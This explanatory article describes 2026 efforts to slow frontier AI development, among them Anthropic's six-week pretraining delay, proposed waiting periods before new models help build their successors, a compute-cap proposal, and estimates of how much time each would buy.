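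The companies also have reasons to hold back from any agreement. Each might prefer that all of them slow down but would fall behind if it slowed down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world does not yet have the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Anthropic has suggested arms-control treaties on nuclear missiles as a loose model. It said the leading laboratories would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, one of those critics, doubted that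 the company really wanted to slow down.

### Buying time

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) includes the passage, and one commenter there asked how outsiders could tell a real pause from a gap the schedule would have had anyway.

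The delay probably does little to postpone dangerous AI, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median setback of two to three days, although Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

A delay of a few days can still be useful if people do different work in the meantime. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related work. If 100 people spend six weeks on this, they do more than 11 person-years of work. But extra staff can't speed up the appearance of faults that emerge only after months of use.

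Longer delays would require more of the research to stop. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones, and Amodei has proposed that all companies wait 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of these rules. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by about 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delays were this short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not delay superintelligence that long.

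*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, with independent auditors checking the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would gain about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to negotiate a more lasting agreement.
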